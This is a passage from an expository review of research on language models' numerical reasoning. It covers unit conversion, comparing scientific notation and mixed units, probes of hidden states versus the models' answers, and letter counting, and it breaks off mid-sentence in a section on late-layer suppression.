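Qwen2.5-Math scores very low on "unit conversion" but still solves more than four fifths of the problems, probably because of how the prompt defines the task. The model is told to pick out the numbers with units that are required to solve a problem, but not to solve it. In the annotators' example, a garden has an area of 30 square metres and a perimeter of 22 metres, and the expected answer is those two quantities, with no conversion.

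Ouyang and colleagues observed that the specialised mathematics models often ignored such instructions and solved the whole problem instead. A low score can therefore reflect a failure to follow the prompt. Even Claude Opus 4.6's score of 69.8 for number conversion doesn't show that the model has trouble reading numbers, because it also had to decide which numbers were relevant.

The benchmark could still help answer the question about conversions, because its smaller questions come from the same problems as the whole ones. One could take the problems on which a model identifies the quantities and does the arithmetic correctly, and count how often it still gets the whole problem wrong. One can't get this count from the main published scores, which are averages for each kind of question.

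An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), in *STaD*, instead supplied the solution one step at a time until the model could finish it. In one of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and another 4, and she sells the rest for $2 each. If a model fails, it gets the problem again with the hint that Janet uses 7 eggs. If it still fails, it is also told that 9 are left. A model that succeeds only after the second hint presumably had trouble subtracting 7 from 16. The hints are cumulative, so the method can't show whether the 9 alone would have been enough.

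Without the supplied numbers, an outline of the steps was usually not enough. When An and colleagues replaced the numbers with uninformative placeholders, accuracy fell from 100% to about 12% in the three models they checked.

An and colleagues tested six small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, partly on problems about dates and times. When the models only had to convert units of time, they succeeded in 33 to 70% of cases, depending on the model. In whole problems, this conversion was one of the steps where some models most often needed help. An and colleagues conclude that models can have a skill but fail to apply it in context.

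Their figures don't establish this, because small errors at each step add up even if combining the steps causes no extra difficulty. One group of 61 problems required a unit conversion, two calculations with durations, another conversion and an answer in a set format. If a model's errors at these steps were independent, its expected accuracy on the whole problem would be

*u* × *d* × *d* × *u* × *f*,

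where *u*, *d* and *f* are its separate accuracies in unit conversion, duration arithmetic and formatting. The last two columns compare this product with the share of the 61 problems that each model solved without help.

| Model | Unit conversion alone | Duration arithmetic alone | Expected on whole problem | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 70% | 71% | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 51% | 54% | 4% | 46% |
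| Granite 3.3 (8B) | 60% | 69% | 11% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 42% | 50% | 2% | 13% |
| Granite 3.3 (2B) | 37% | 55% | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 33% | 42% | 1% | 10% |

All six models did better than the product of their accuracies on the separate steps predicts. The prediction is rough, since those accuracies come from a wider range of problems and a model that gets one step right may be more likely to get the next one right. Some steps may also be easier in context than alone. On GSM8K, the same models solved 78 to 94% of whole problems but scored 11 to 29% on the separate task of extracting the quantities from the text.

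The order of the help also exaggerates the role of conversion. The 61 problems begin with a unit conversion and the help always begins with the first step, so any model that needs help receives the converted value. This happens even if the model could have done the conversion itself and failed only at a later step. Testing whether models fail to use conversions they can do would require selecting the problems in the same way as for the conditional gap.

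## Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

A written solution shows which conversion went wrong, but not what the model's hidden states contained. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) examined both answers and hidden states by asking models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", where the first number is 570 in scientific notation. In seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, probes of the hidden states identified the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time.

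Much of the difference between the probes and the models probably comes from the number of examples, since the probes were trained on 8,000 and the models were given only one. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that a model has a result it can't use.

### The pairs, the prompt and the probes

Yuchi and colleagues generated 11,200 pairs of numbers, 1,400 for each length from two to nine digits. They converted one randomly chosen number in each pair to scientific notation. They used 8,000 pairs for training, 1,600 for choosing settings and 1,600 for testing. A model that ignored the exponent and compared 5.7 with 580 would always choose the ordinary number as the larger and be right about half the time.

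The prompt gave one solved example, in which 9.9 × 10² is larger than 100, followed by the test question. The model had to write the larger number straight away. Yuchi and colleagues report that models can convert 5.7 × 10² to 570 and that they ranked numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, so each part of the task is easy by itself. However, the test set wasn't limited to pairs whose conversion the model had got right, and no condition let the models write the conversion first, so the study doesn't measure a conditional gap.

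The probes used hidden states from the same question without the solved example. Linear regressions used the state at a number's last token to predict the number's base-2 logarithm. Linear classifiers used the state at the end of the question to predict whether the first number was larger.

In Mistral 7B, a magnitude probe trained on both notations had a median error of 2.3%, but on numbers in real scientific papers the error was 19.06%. Even an error of 2.3% is too large to tell 5.7 × 10² from 580, which is only 1.8% larger. Across all the models, rankings based on the magnitude probes were no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%.

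A probe trained on one notation also worked poorly on the other. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variation among numbers in scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained only 34% of the variation among ordinary decimals. Yuchi and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training data. It could also mean that the model represents 570 and 5.7 × 10² somewhat differently, and that the mixed probe found a measure that works for both.

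The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly. The last two columns show the models' answers after further training, or fine-tuning, on the 8,000 training pairs.

| Model | Answer, one example | Ranking probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with probe objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 70.00 | 98.88 | 96.19 | 99.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (7B) | 64.19 | 97.38 | 84.06 | 95.19 |
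| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama (8B) | 57.81 | 95.62 | 86.69 | 89.69 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | 55.06 | 94.81 | 96.44 | 95.81 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 53.44 | 93.50 | 87.75 | 90.25 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 50.81 | 98.44 | 94.44 | 94.56 |
| Mistral (7B) | 50.00 | 96.44 | 95.69 | 99.31 |
| Average | 57.33 | 96.44 | 91.61 | 94.83 |

With 1,600 questions, a model that guessed would score between about 47.5% and 52.5%, so Llama 2 and Mistral did no better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 2025, answered 94.19% of the questions correctly, and its smaller version answered 92.12%. Both made more errors when the numbers were close. Yuchi and colleagues could not probe these two models because the models' hidden states aren't public.

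### Whether the models had compared the numbers

The ranking probe might be doing the comparison itself. Suppose the hidden state *h* at the end of the question contains both magnitudes in a form that a linear probe can read. There are then weights *u* and *v* such that

*u* · *h* ≈ log₂ *a* and *v* · *h* ≈ log₂ *b*,

and therefore

(*u* − *v*) · *h* ≈ log₂(*a*/*b*),

which is positive whenever *a* is larger. A linear classifier can learn the weights *u* − *v* from examples and rank the pair even if the model never did.

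Both magnitudes could well be available at that position. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) probed Llama 2 on addition questions and could read each number at any later position, though less accurately at the last one. Yuchi and colleagues used their method.

To check whether the classifier merely subtracts, one can compare it with a regression trained to predict log₂(*a*/*b*) from the same state. In three of the seven models, the classifier and the regression ranked pairs about equally well, as one would expect from subtraction. In the other four, the classifier was much better on close pairs, and Yuchi and colleagues presume that these models compare the numbers internally. That is plausible, but a classifier trained only on which number is larger has an advantage on close pairs over a regression that must also fit large differences.

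### Whether the information comes too late

For numbers in scientific notation, the probes that recovered magnitude most accurately were near the top of the network. Rankings became accurate in later layers than magnitudes did. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that this information probably becomes available too late in the forward pass for the model to use it in its answer.

Patching experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest roughly by which layer a model must work out a number's magnitude to use it in the first word of an answer. They had Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, add four-digit numbers, and replaced the hidden states at the first number with states from a run in which that number was 9999. Before layer 14, this changed the sum greatly. After layer 20, it had almost no effect, while replacing the state at the last token had a large effect. By then the model had evidently moved the information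 it needed to the end of the question. If it treats comparisons the same way, a magnitude that becomes precise only at layer 25, say, would come too late to be moved there.

Yuchi and colleagues also averaged the accuracy of the probes on the first three layers. These probes did poorly, but the models in which they did better also tended to give more correct answers. The best ranking probes show no apparent relationship of this kind. Llama 2, for example, has the second-highest probe score in the table but the second-lowest answer score. This fits the idea that a model can use the information only if it forms in the early layers. But the comparison covers only seven models, and a newer model such as Qwen3 may both have better early layers and interpret the prompt better.

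*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Cacioli asked models of similar size to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and Llama 3 (8B) got 78.5% right. Cacioli then shifted Llama's hidden states along the direction that a probe had identified with magnitude. At layer 5, this changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the numbers were most clearly arranged by size, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random shift.

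Early magnitudes therefore seem to matter more in Llama 3. The contrast was much weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 at an early layer and 2.3 at a late one. Cacioli estimated the direction from 26 numbers in states with 4,096 components, so many other directions would have fitted equally well. The late layers may also use magnitudes in a form that this method misses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in image models that count objects. The count was readable in the final-layer states at the objects, but those states did not influence the answer. Middle-layer states did influence it, although the count was hard to read there.

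However, this lateness can't be a fixed limit of these models, because fine-tuning corrected most of the errors without adding any layers and changed only small parts of the attention mechanism. If the information arrived late, that was because of how the model had learned to process these numbers. A direct test would be to copy the state at "10²" from a late layer into an earlier one and check whether the answer improves. Yuchi and colleagues did not try this.

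### A trained probe and an untrained answer

When a model must choose between two one-token answers, its choice depends on a linear function of the final hidden state, much like a probe's. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) makes this point about predicting deaths from medical notes. The model's preference is approximately

(*w*₁ − *w*₂) · *h*,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the fixed weights that turn the state into scores for the two answers. A probe calculates *w* · *h* + *b*, with *w* and *b* fitted to thousands of examples of the task. The model's weights come from predicting text in general and have to serve every other task as well.

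A probe can therefore be more accurate than the model's answers just by correcting a bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's score for the first number minus its score for the second is −3 when the first is larger and −5 when the second is. The model always names the second number and gets half the questions right. Moving the cut-off from 0 to −4 would make every answer correct, because the model's own scores already separate the two cases.

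Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found almost exactly this in a test of logic. They asked Qwen3 (0.6B) whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It always answered "yes", so it scored 50%, while a probe reached 89.8%. But when a random valid conclusion was compared with a random invalid one, the model's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more for the valid conclusion 88.7% of the time. Changing only the cut-off for answering "yes" raised accuracy to 81.0%. Including four solved examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, and letting the model reason in writing raised it to 90.2%. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden had therefore reached the output, but a strong bias towards "yes" masked it.

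Shifting the cut-off doesn't fix every failure. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, some larger models' scores were inversely related to the correct answers, so no cut-off could help. In a task about following long paths on a grid, neither the probe nor the scores were much use for identifying the correct answer, so training a probe doesn't automatically produce a gap between the two.

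The number comparisons show signs of a similar bias. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always named the second number, whatever the values. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama 2 switched to always naming the number in the other position, so it was copying the position of the right answer in the example. They say that answer came second in the original prompt, but the printed prompt has it first, so it is unclear which order produced which bias. It is almost impossible to tell from such a model's answers whether it had ranked the numbers. The scores it gave the two numbers might have shown this, but the study doesn't report them.

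More examples helped every model, and most of the improvement came within the first five. Alternating the position of the right answer across the five examples removed the position bias in Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, but not in the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yuchi and colleagues emphasise the one-example results because they think basic numeracy should need little prompting. That is a reasonable standard for a useful model, but one-example results make it harder to tell whether a model failed to use the ranking or failed to work out the task.

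Results on close pairs are the best evidence that more than bias is involved. Even with five examples, the small models stayed near chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%, whereas GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got 75 to 85% right. The ranking probes also did worse on close pairs, but in four of the small models they were still much more accurate than the other methods. The models' answers also got worse as the numbers got longer, but the probes' accuracy did not fall.

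### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning trained the models to answer using the same 8,000 examples that had trained the probes. The average accuracy of their answers rose from 57.33% to 91.61%, which removed about four fifths of the errors. The average accuracy gap between probes and answers shrank from 39 percentage points to 5, and Llama 3.1's answers became more accurate than its probe had been.

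This comparison is fairer, but it has the opposite weakness because fine-tuning changes the model and may teach it to compare the numbers when it didn't before, whereas a probe can only read what is already in the hidden states. The small remaining gap therefore doesn't prove that the original models could have answered correctly with a better prompt, but it does show that the original 39 points reflect both access to the hidden states and training on the task.

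Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) noted this imbalance earlier in *Cognitive Dissonance*, where they compared probes with direct answers on factual questions and only the probes had been trained. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, its answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two sets of questions and 1.7 points lower on a third.

Yuchi and colleagues then tested whether better internal rankings lead to better answers. They fine-tuned the models again with a second objective,

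total loss = loss on the written answer + 0.02 × loss of the ranking probe,

where the probe read a layer 90% of the way through the network. Training thus rewarded the model for making the ranking easy to read as well as for writing the right number. Average accuracy rose to 94.83%, which removed more than a third of the remaining errors.

The benefit varied by model. The Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 11 points, and Llama 2 gained almost nothing. Llama 3.1 answered about ten fewer questions correctly out of 1,600, which could easily be chance. A similar objective for magnitudes brought no improvement, presumably because the magnitude probes were already very accurate on these pairs. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. The results support this, but the added objective also gives the model a second training signal about the right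 answer, which might help even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.

### Whether the models use what the probes read

Yuchi and colleagues did not alter hidden states while a model was answering, and they list this as a limitation. Zhu and colleagues did, and found that patching the hidden states at the words around the numbers had almost no effect on a sum, even though a probe could read the numbers there. They describe these copies of the numbers as memorised rather than used. But when they pushed Mistral's states at layers 14 to 19 along the direction for a larger result, the model wrote a larger number 73% of the time.

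Even a good probe may rely partly on information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided the features that a probe relied on into those that also affected the model's output and those that did not. Removing features from the first group changed the model's answers substantially more often than removing the same number from the second. This method could show how much of the ranking probe's success on the number pairs comes from information that the model uses.

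A probe may also succeed through a cue that has little to do with the task. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether models recognise parallel phrases in Latin sermons. Probes on small Llama models had ranking scores of about 0.93 out of 1, while the same models' answers scored 0.17 to 0.18. But ranking phrases only by their distance from each other in the text scored 0.98, and the prompts hid that cue by shuffling the phrases. When prompted, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored 0.90 and 0.91.

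### Other prompts and newer models

The finding that models always rank numbers in the same notation correctly also depends on the prompt. In Cacioli's test, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (7B) ranked ordinary numerals almost perfectly, but Mistral 7B Instruct scored 50% because it chose its answers by their position. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 Instruct, one of the models in the table, always ranked 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in a question-and-answer format and always correctly in a simpler one.

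Format can matter just as much for mixed expressions. Cacioli's first prompts produced 50% accuracy. After Cacioli labelled the options A and B and used the models' normal chat format, Llama 3 and Mistral got 75 to 79% right. Yuchi and colleagues gave all seven open models, including those trained for chat, plain text marked "Q:" and "A:", so a different format might have raised some of the scores. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that unfamiliar numeral scripts and formats lowered accuracy in arithmetic, and that solved examples or an explicit key to the numerals greatly narrowed the gap.

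No one appears to have directly replicated the scientific-notation experiment or published a result for the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-4.1, which scored 94%, is more than a year old and answered without reasoning, so current models probably do better. The closest follow-up is *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026), which replaces scientific notation with units of measurement. It covers newer open models with up to 32 billion parameters and includes interventions on hidden states, which the earlier study lacked.

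## Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

To decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, a model could convert 1.2 m to 120 cm and then compare 110 with 120. If it answers wrongly, it may have computed the 120 too late, or not at all. It could instead have combined two rough cues: 110 is a much larger number than 1.2, and a metre is a much larger unit than a centimetre. In experiments published in June 2026, Sasaki and colleagues found that such cues explain the immediate answers of small and medium-sized open models better than conversion does, though the results don't rule out that the models also convert.

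### How close the two quantities are

The experiments covered five sets of units: metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for length and for mass. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000. The seven models were the base versions of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion), plus the chat versions of the two smaller Qwen3 models. Every model had to answer immediately with one of the two quantities.

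Sasaki and colleagues measured how far apart two quantities are with a margin,

margin = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*(*u*₁) − log *s*(*u*₂),

where *r* is the number, *s*(*u*) is the size of its unit and the logarithms are in base 10. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with unit sizes in metres, it is

log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04.

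So 1.2 m is slightly larger than 110 cm. A margin of 1 or −1 would mean that one quantity is ten times the other.

Qwen3-4B-Base got nearly every answer right when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other. It got 92 to 93% right when the ratio was between about 3 and 10, and 87 to 88% when it was between 1.6 and 3. For closer pairs, accuracy fell to 75 to 79%. All seven models showed this decline. Pairs that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than pairs from one system.

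The decline does not show that the models failed to convert, because a model that converted imprecisely would also make most of its mistakes on close pairs. Position bias distorted some of the answers about scientific notation, but it is not the main cause of the decline here. When Sasaki and colleagues reversed the order of the quantities, Qwen3-4B-Base still chose the same quantity 93.9% of the time.

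### One common scale or two separate cues

The two explanations correspond to two ways of grouping the terms of the margin. A model that converts would first combine each number with its unit, which puts both quantities on a common scale (log 1.1 ≈ 0.04 and log 1.2 ≈ 0.08), and then compare them. A model that uses separate cues would compare the numbers with each other (log 110 − log 1.2 ≈ 1.96) and the units with each other (−2), and then add the results.

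Adding the two differences exactly also gives −0.04, so a model could always be right without converting either quantity. The method is unreliable only if the differences are rough. In the roughest version, the model represents only that the first number is larger and the second unit is larger. Both are also true of 130 cm and 1.2 m, where the first quantity is larger, so a model with only this information would get one of the two comparisons wrong.

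Direction can't be the whole explanation, however. The first number and the second unit are also larger in both "9,000 cm or 2 m" and "110 cm or 90 m", but the answers are opposite. Qwen3-4B-Base almost never failed on pairs as far apart as these, so it must have used at least a rough estimate of how much the numbers and units differed.

The 75 to 79% on close pairs is harder to interpret. The test allowed both quantities to have the same unit, in which case the larger number is always the right answer and no conversion is needed. If many of the close pairs shared a unit, the model did worse than 75% on those that required a conversion.

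### Predicting the model's preferences

To compare the explanations, Sasaki and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other. They took the average log-probability of the tokens in the first quantity and subtracted the same average for the second. They then tried to predict this preference from features of the question, fitting on 20,000 pairs and testing on 5,000 others.

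The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each set of features explained for metric lengths. A score of 0% means the features predicted preferences no better than always guessing the average. Close pairs have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Features | Method of prediction | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
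| Both quantities on a common scale | weighted sum | 69% | 3.5% |
| Number difference and unit difference | weighted sum | 71% | 6% |
| Only the directions of those differences | weighted sum | 82% | 76% |
| Both quantities on a common scale | small neural network | 87% | 36% |
| Number difference and unit difference | small neural network | 96% | 74% |

The contrast between 3.5% and 76% on close pairs exaggerates the case against conversion. A weighted sum of exact values changes gradually, so if it fits pairs that differ by a factor of 1,000, it predicts almost no preference between two nearly equal quantities. A language model may still strongly prefer one of them. The exact number and unit differences reach only 6% for the same reason. Directions do much better partly because they can switch abruptly from one answer to the other.

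A neural network can produce such jumps from any of the features, so it allows a fairer comparison. With this network, common-scale sizes explain 36% of the variation on close pairs, and number and unit differences explain 74%. The gap is smaller but still large, which means the language model's preferences depend on how the lengths are written. For example, "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "1.1 m or 120 cm" describe the same two lengths in the same order, but the number and unit cues are reversed. A model that relied only on converted lengths should have the same preference in both cases.

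Part of this dependence could come from the measure of preference, because Qwen3 tokenizes numbers mostly digit by digit, so longer numbers have more tokens to average over. Sasaki and colleagues tested a related possibility by replacing the number difference with the difference in first digits, the difference in the number of digits, or both. Even together with the unit cues, these features explained at most 19% of the variation on close pairs, so number length is unlikely to be the main reason.

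The other models showed the same pattern. Across the five base models and the 4-billion-parameter chat model, Sasaki and colleagues found that the directions of the two differences accounted for 35 to 54% of the variation that the margin left unexplained, while the common-scale sizes accounted for at most about 2%. These figures come from weighted sums, so they too favour the directions.

The simplest cues, which record only the direction of a difference, failed in one of the five unit settings. On close pairs that mixed metric and imperial lengths, they did slightly worse than always predicting the average preference (−6%). This is probably because they treat a yard and a metre, which differ by only about 9%, the same way as a millimetre and a kilometre. A much broader set of rough features, which included the identity of each unit, still explained 64% of the variation, so the models may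 have learned more about particular pairs of units than which one is larger.

### Changing the hidden states

Features can predict a preference without helping to produce it. Sasaki and colleagues therefore changed the models' hidden states using distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method learns a rotation of the hidden state that gathers the information about a chosen variable into one block of values. An experimenter can then replace that block alone, whereas ordinary patching often replaces the whole state. Sasaki and colleagues used one block of 512 values for the number difference and another block of 512 for the unit difference.

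Each trial combined three questions. An invented example shows how:

| Question | What the trial uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 110 cm or 1.2 m? | the question the model must answer | |
| 900 mm or 3 km? | number difference | 2.48 |
| 4 cm or 9 m? | unit difference | −2 |

The experimenter copies the number block from the second question and the unit block from the third into the first. The new sum is 2.48 − 2 = 0.48, which is positive, so the model should now answer "110 cm". The second quantity is the right answer to all three original questions, so copying an answer from one of them couldn't produce this result.

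Under the common-scale explanation, the blocks represent the sizes of the first and second quantities. The experimenter would take 0.9 m from the second question and 9 m from the third, and the model should still answer "1.2 m". Sasaki and colleagues learned a separate rotation for each explanation and counted how often the output matched that explanation's prediction. Half the trials required a changed answer, so chance was 50%.

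The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model has just read everything it needs. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the number and unit blocks produced the predicted answer in 88% of trials at layer 8 and about 94% at layers 16 and 20. In a further test, all the explanations had to produce the same changes of answer, so that none had easier trials than the others. Averaged over layers 18, 20 and 22, the success rates were:

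- 89% for the number difference and the unit difference;
- 81% for both quantities on a common scale;
- 81% for the number difference and the size of each unit separately;
- 78% for the two numbers and two units as four separate variables.

Swapping the sources of the number and unit blocks or using random rotations brought the success rate close to 50%. The number and unit differences also outperformed the alternatives in the other models tested, in all five unit settings and with a second wording of the question.

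These results support separate cues less strongly than the predictions of preferences do. Changing the common-scale blocks worked 81% of the time, far above chance, so the hidden states probably also contain some information about the converted sizes. The interventions also don't show that the cues are rough, because the expected answers came from exact differences, so the only evidence on that point is the predictions of preferences.

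A regression could also predict the margin from Qwen3-4B-Base's state at layer 18. But the regression, like the ranking probes of Yuchi and colleagues, may have done the calculation instead of the model.

The method also depends on an assumption about how models store information. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak conditions, one can match any neural network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, such mappings reached 100% success even with untrained language models that had random weights. Sasaki and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing only rotations. But a rotation may miss a converted length that the model stores in a more complicated form, which would make the common-scale explanation look weaker than it is.

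The researchers also chose the candidate explanations themselves, and they acknowledge that a model could use exact calculation alongside heuristics. The largest model they tested has 32 billion parameters, and much larger models may compare quantities differently.

### Knowing a conversion and applying it

A model may be able to state that a metre is 100 centimetres but not use this fact in an immediate comparison. Sasaki and colleagues asked a version of Qwen3 (4B) that reasons in writing to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm. It converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as longer. This makes it likely that the base model has the fact too, but the example comes from a differently trained model, and the study gives no accuracy for written answers. They also didn't test the conversion ("How many centimetres is 1.2 m?") and the plain comparison ("Which is larger, 110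 or 120?") separately, so the study doesn't measure a conditional gap.

People also seem to process numbers and units separately. In *Testing a model of componential processing of multi-symbol numbers*, Huber, Bahnmueller and colleagues (2015) found that people took longer to choose the larger length when the number and the unit favoured different answers, as in "3 cm or 6 mm", than when they favoured the same one, as in "3 mm or 6 cm". Using the number and the unit as separate cues therefore doesn't show that someone doesn't know how to convert between the units.

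Cues about which number or unit is larger are not enough when the answer has to be in another unit. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models from 2024 to give facts such as the distance between two cities in a specified unit, without explanation. They scored each answer out of 100 by its percentage error. For cities in countries that use kilometres, the three largest models, with 70 to 72 billion parameters, averaged 73 in kilometres, but their scores in other units were 58% lower. When these models could explain their answers first, their scores in other units were 4% below the original kilometre score. The four smaller models improved much less, from 64% below their kilometre score to 42% below.

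The large models evidently had most of the facts they needed but often could not combine them immediately. However, the averages include rare and obsolete units such as the Cape foot. For miles, Llama 3.3 (70B)'s score fell only from 75 to 71. It may have converted the distances well or learned many of them in miles.

Results from September 2026 show that a model can give the wrong answer when it skips a unit conversion. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrote word problems so that the lengths or volumes were in a smaller unit than the one requested for the answer. Mistral Small 4, which typically wrote only 11 tokens, got 98% of the original problems right but 70% of the rewritten ones. One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 cm long. The model wrote "3630 centimeters" and then answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

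Of its 301 wrong answers to the rewritten problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten, as expected if it did the arithmetic correctly but skipped the conversion. Nearly all of these came from two of the four types of problem. Qwen3.5 (4B) typically wrote 168 tokens and got 99.8% of the same problems right. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much the longer answers helped.

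If no layer computes the converted value, such as 120 cm for 1.2 m, copying a late layer's state into an earlier one can't correct the error. The model has to be prompted to convert, for example by asking it to give both lengths in centimetres first.

A model could answer "Which is more, half a dozen or two?" from rough cues, because it only needs to treat "half a dozen" as meaning several. To answer "What is half a dozen plus seven?", it needs the exact value, six, or a memorised answer to the whole question. A correct answer to the first question may therefore not mean that the model can answer the second.

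## Counting letters when the right count is present but overridden

A model may also give a wrong number because its last layers override the right one. When asked how many p's are in "apple", several small open models do little better than guessing, yet probes can usually read the right count from their early and middle layers. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, conclude that the last layers suppress it. This would be the opposite of converting "half a dozen" to six too late, and more layers would not necessarily help. There is fairly good evidence that the models hold some information about the count, but much weaker evidence that late layers suppress it.

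### What the models answered

The study, published in April 2026, covers the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 (3B), Llama 3.1 (8B), Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) and Gemma 2 (2B and 9B). The base models continued prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is", and their most probable next token counted as the answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across 10,000 prompts, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that and the chat models about 40%.

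The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1, while Llama 3.2 (3B) spread its answers almost evenly over the three counts. Most of the chat models alternated between 1 and 2.

A model that always answers 1 would score 33% on balanced prompts but higher on ordinary words, in which most letters occur only once. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) did not balance the counts, and its scores were much higher, at 71.65% for Mistral 7B, 81.21% for Llama 3.1 (405B) and 89.45% for GPT-4o. Mistral's accuracy fell as the true count rose (a correlation of −0.53), which fits a bias towards low counts.

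Datta and colleagues did not separately test whether the models could spell the words or count letters already written out, so their results don't give a conditional gap.

### Where probes find the count

For each letter, Datta and colleagues collected 1,000 words without it and 1,000 words for each higher count, as long as Wiktionary had enough. They then trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the count. In Qwen2.5 (3B), accuracy depended on the position:

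- above 90% in the first layers for the count within a single token;
- above 80% at the last token of the word, where the model has read all its pieces;
- below 80% in every layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer.

The other models also reached more than 80% in most layers at the last token of the word. The probes could read the right count even when the model went on to give a wrong one. Some information seems to get lost between the word and the end of the prompt, but a probe accuracy somewhat below 80% is still far above the models' 33%. (As with the number comparisons, the probes had thousands of training examples and the prompts contained none.)

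### What else the probes could be reading

Datta and colleagues did not run the usual comparison with probes trained on random labels. They argue that their probes could not have memorised the answers, because none of the test words appeared in training. They add that a simple linear probe has little capacity to memorise and that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling.

This deals with memorisation, but a probe can also succeed on new words by using a cue that is correlated with the count. Suppose there are equal numbers of words with 0, 1, 2 and 3 p's. A probe that detects only whether a word contains a p can get all the zeros right and, by guessing, a third of the rest, for an accuracy of 50%. Word length is another cue, because only fairly long words can contain the same letter three times. Datta and colleagues balanced the counts but not the lengths.

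In *Character Information in Language Models* (November 2026), Acharya, Rimal and colleagues tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared probes at the end of the prompt with predictors that had only simple cues, such as the word's length, which letters it contains and which letter the question is about. In their first set of words, these cues predicted the count so well that hardly any probe did better, so they redesigned the set to make the cues less useful.

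| | First set | Redesigned set |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common count | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Predicting from word length | 43.9% | 25.1% |
| Best prediction from simple facts | 67.6% | 40.4% |
| Models whose probe beat that prediction | 2 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Matching the words for length wasn't enough, because the count could still be predicted from the number of repeated letters and the letter in question. Every word in the redesigned set therefore has exactly two more letters in total than distinct letters. "Puppet", "letter" and "eleven" all meet this condition but have one, two and three e's respectively.

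The best probe beat predictions from the simple facts by 26 percentage points on the redesigned set, so at least some models hold real information about the count. But in both the smallest and the largest models, the probes were only about 10 points more accurate than the models' own answers, a much smaller gap than in the earlier study. The three solved examples in the prompts may explain part of the difference. Acharya and colleagues also used far fewer training words and a single probe for all letters, so their results don't show that the earlier probes relied entirely on shortcuts.

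Even when a probe reads the real count, the model may not have computed that count to answer the question. When Acharya and colleagues replaced the question with a neutral sentence that mentioned the word and the letter, the probes kept about half of their advantage over the simple facts. Much of what they read may therefore come from the model's general knowledge of the word's spelling.

Other work on arithmetic supports this caution. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that every token the experimenters varied, even an irrelevant colour word, left a trace at the end of the prompt, so a probe there may be working from the inputs. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that probes could read some properties of numbers perfectly from an untrained network with random weights. Running the letter probes on an untrained model would be a useful further control.

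### Whether the last layers suppress the count

To find where the right count loses out, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly. At each stage they calculated

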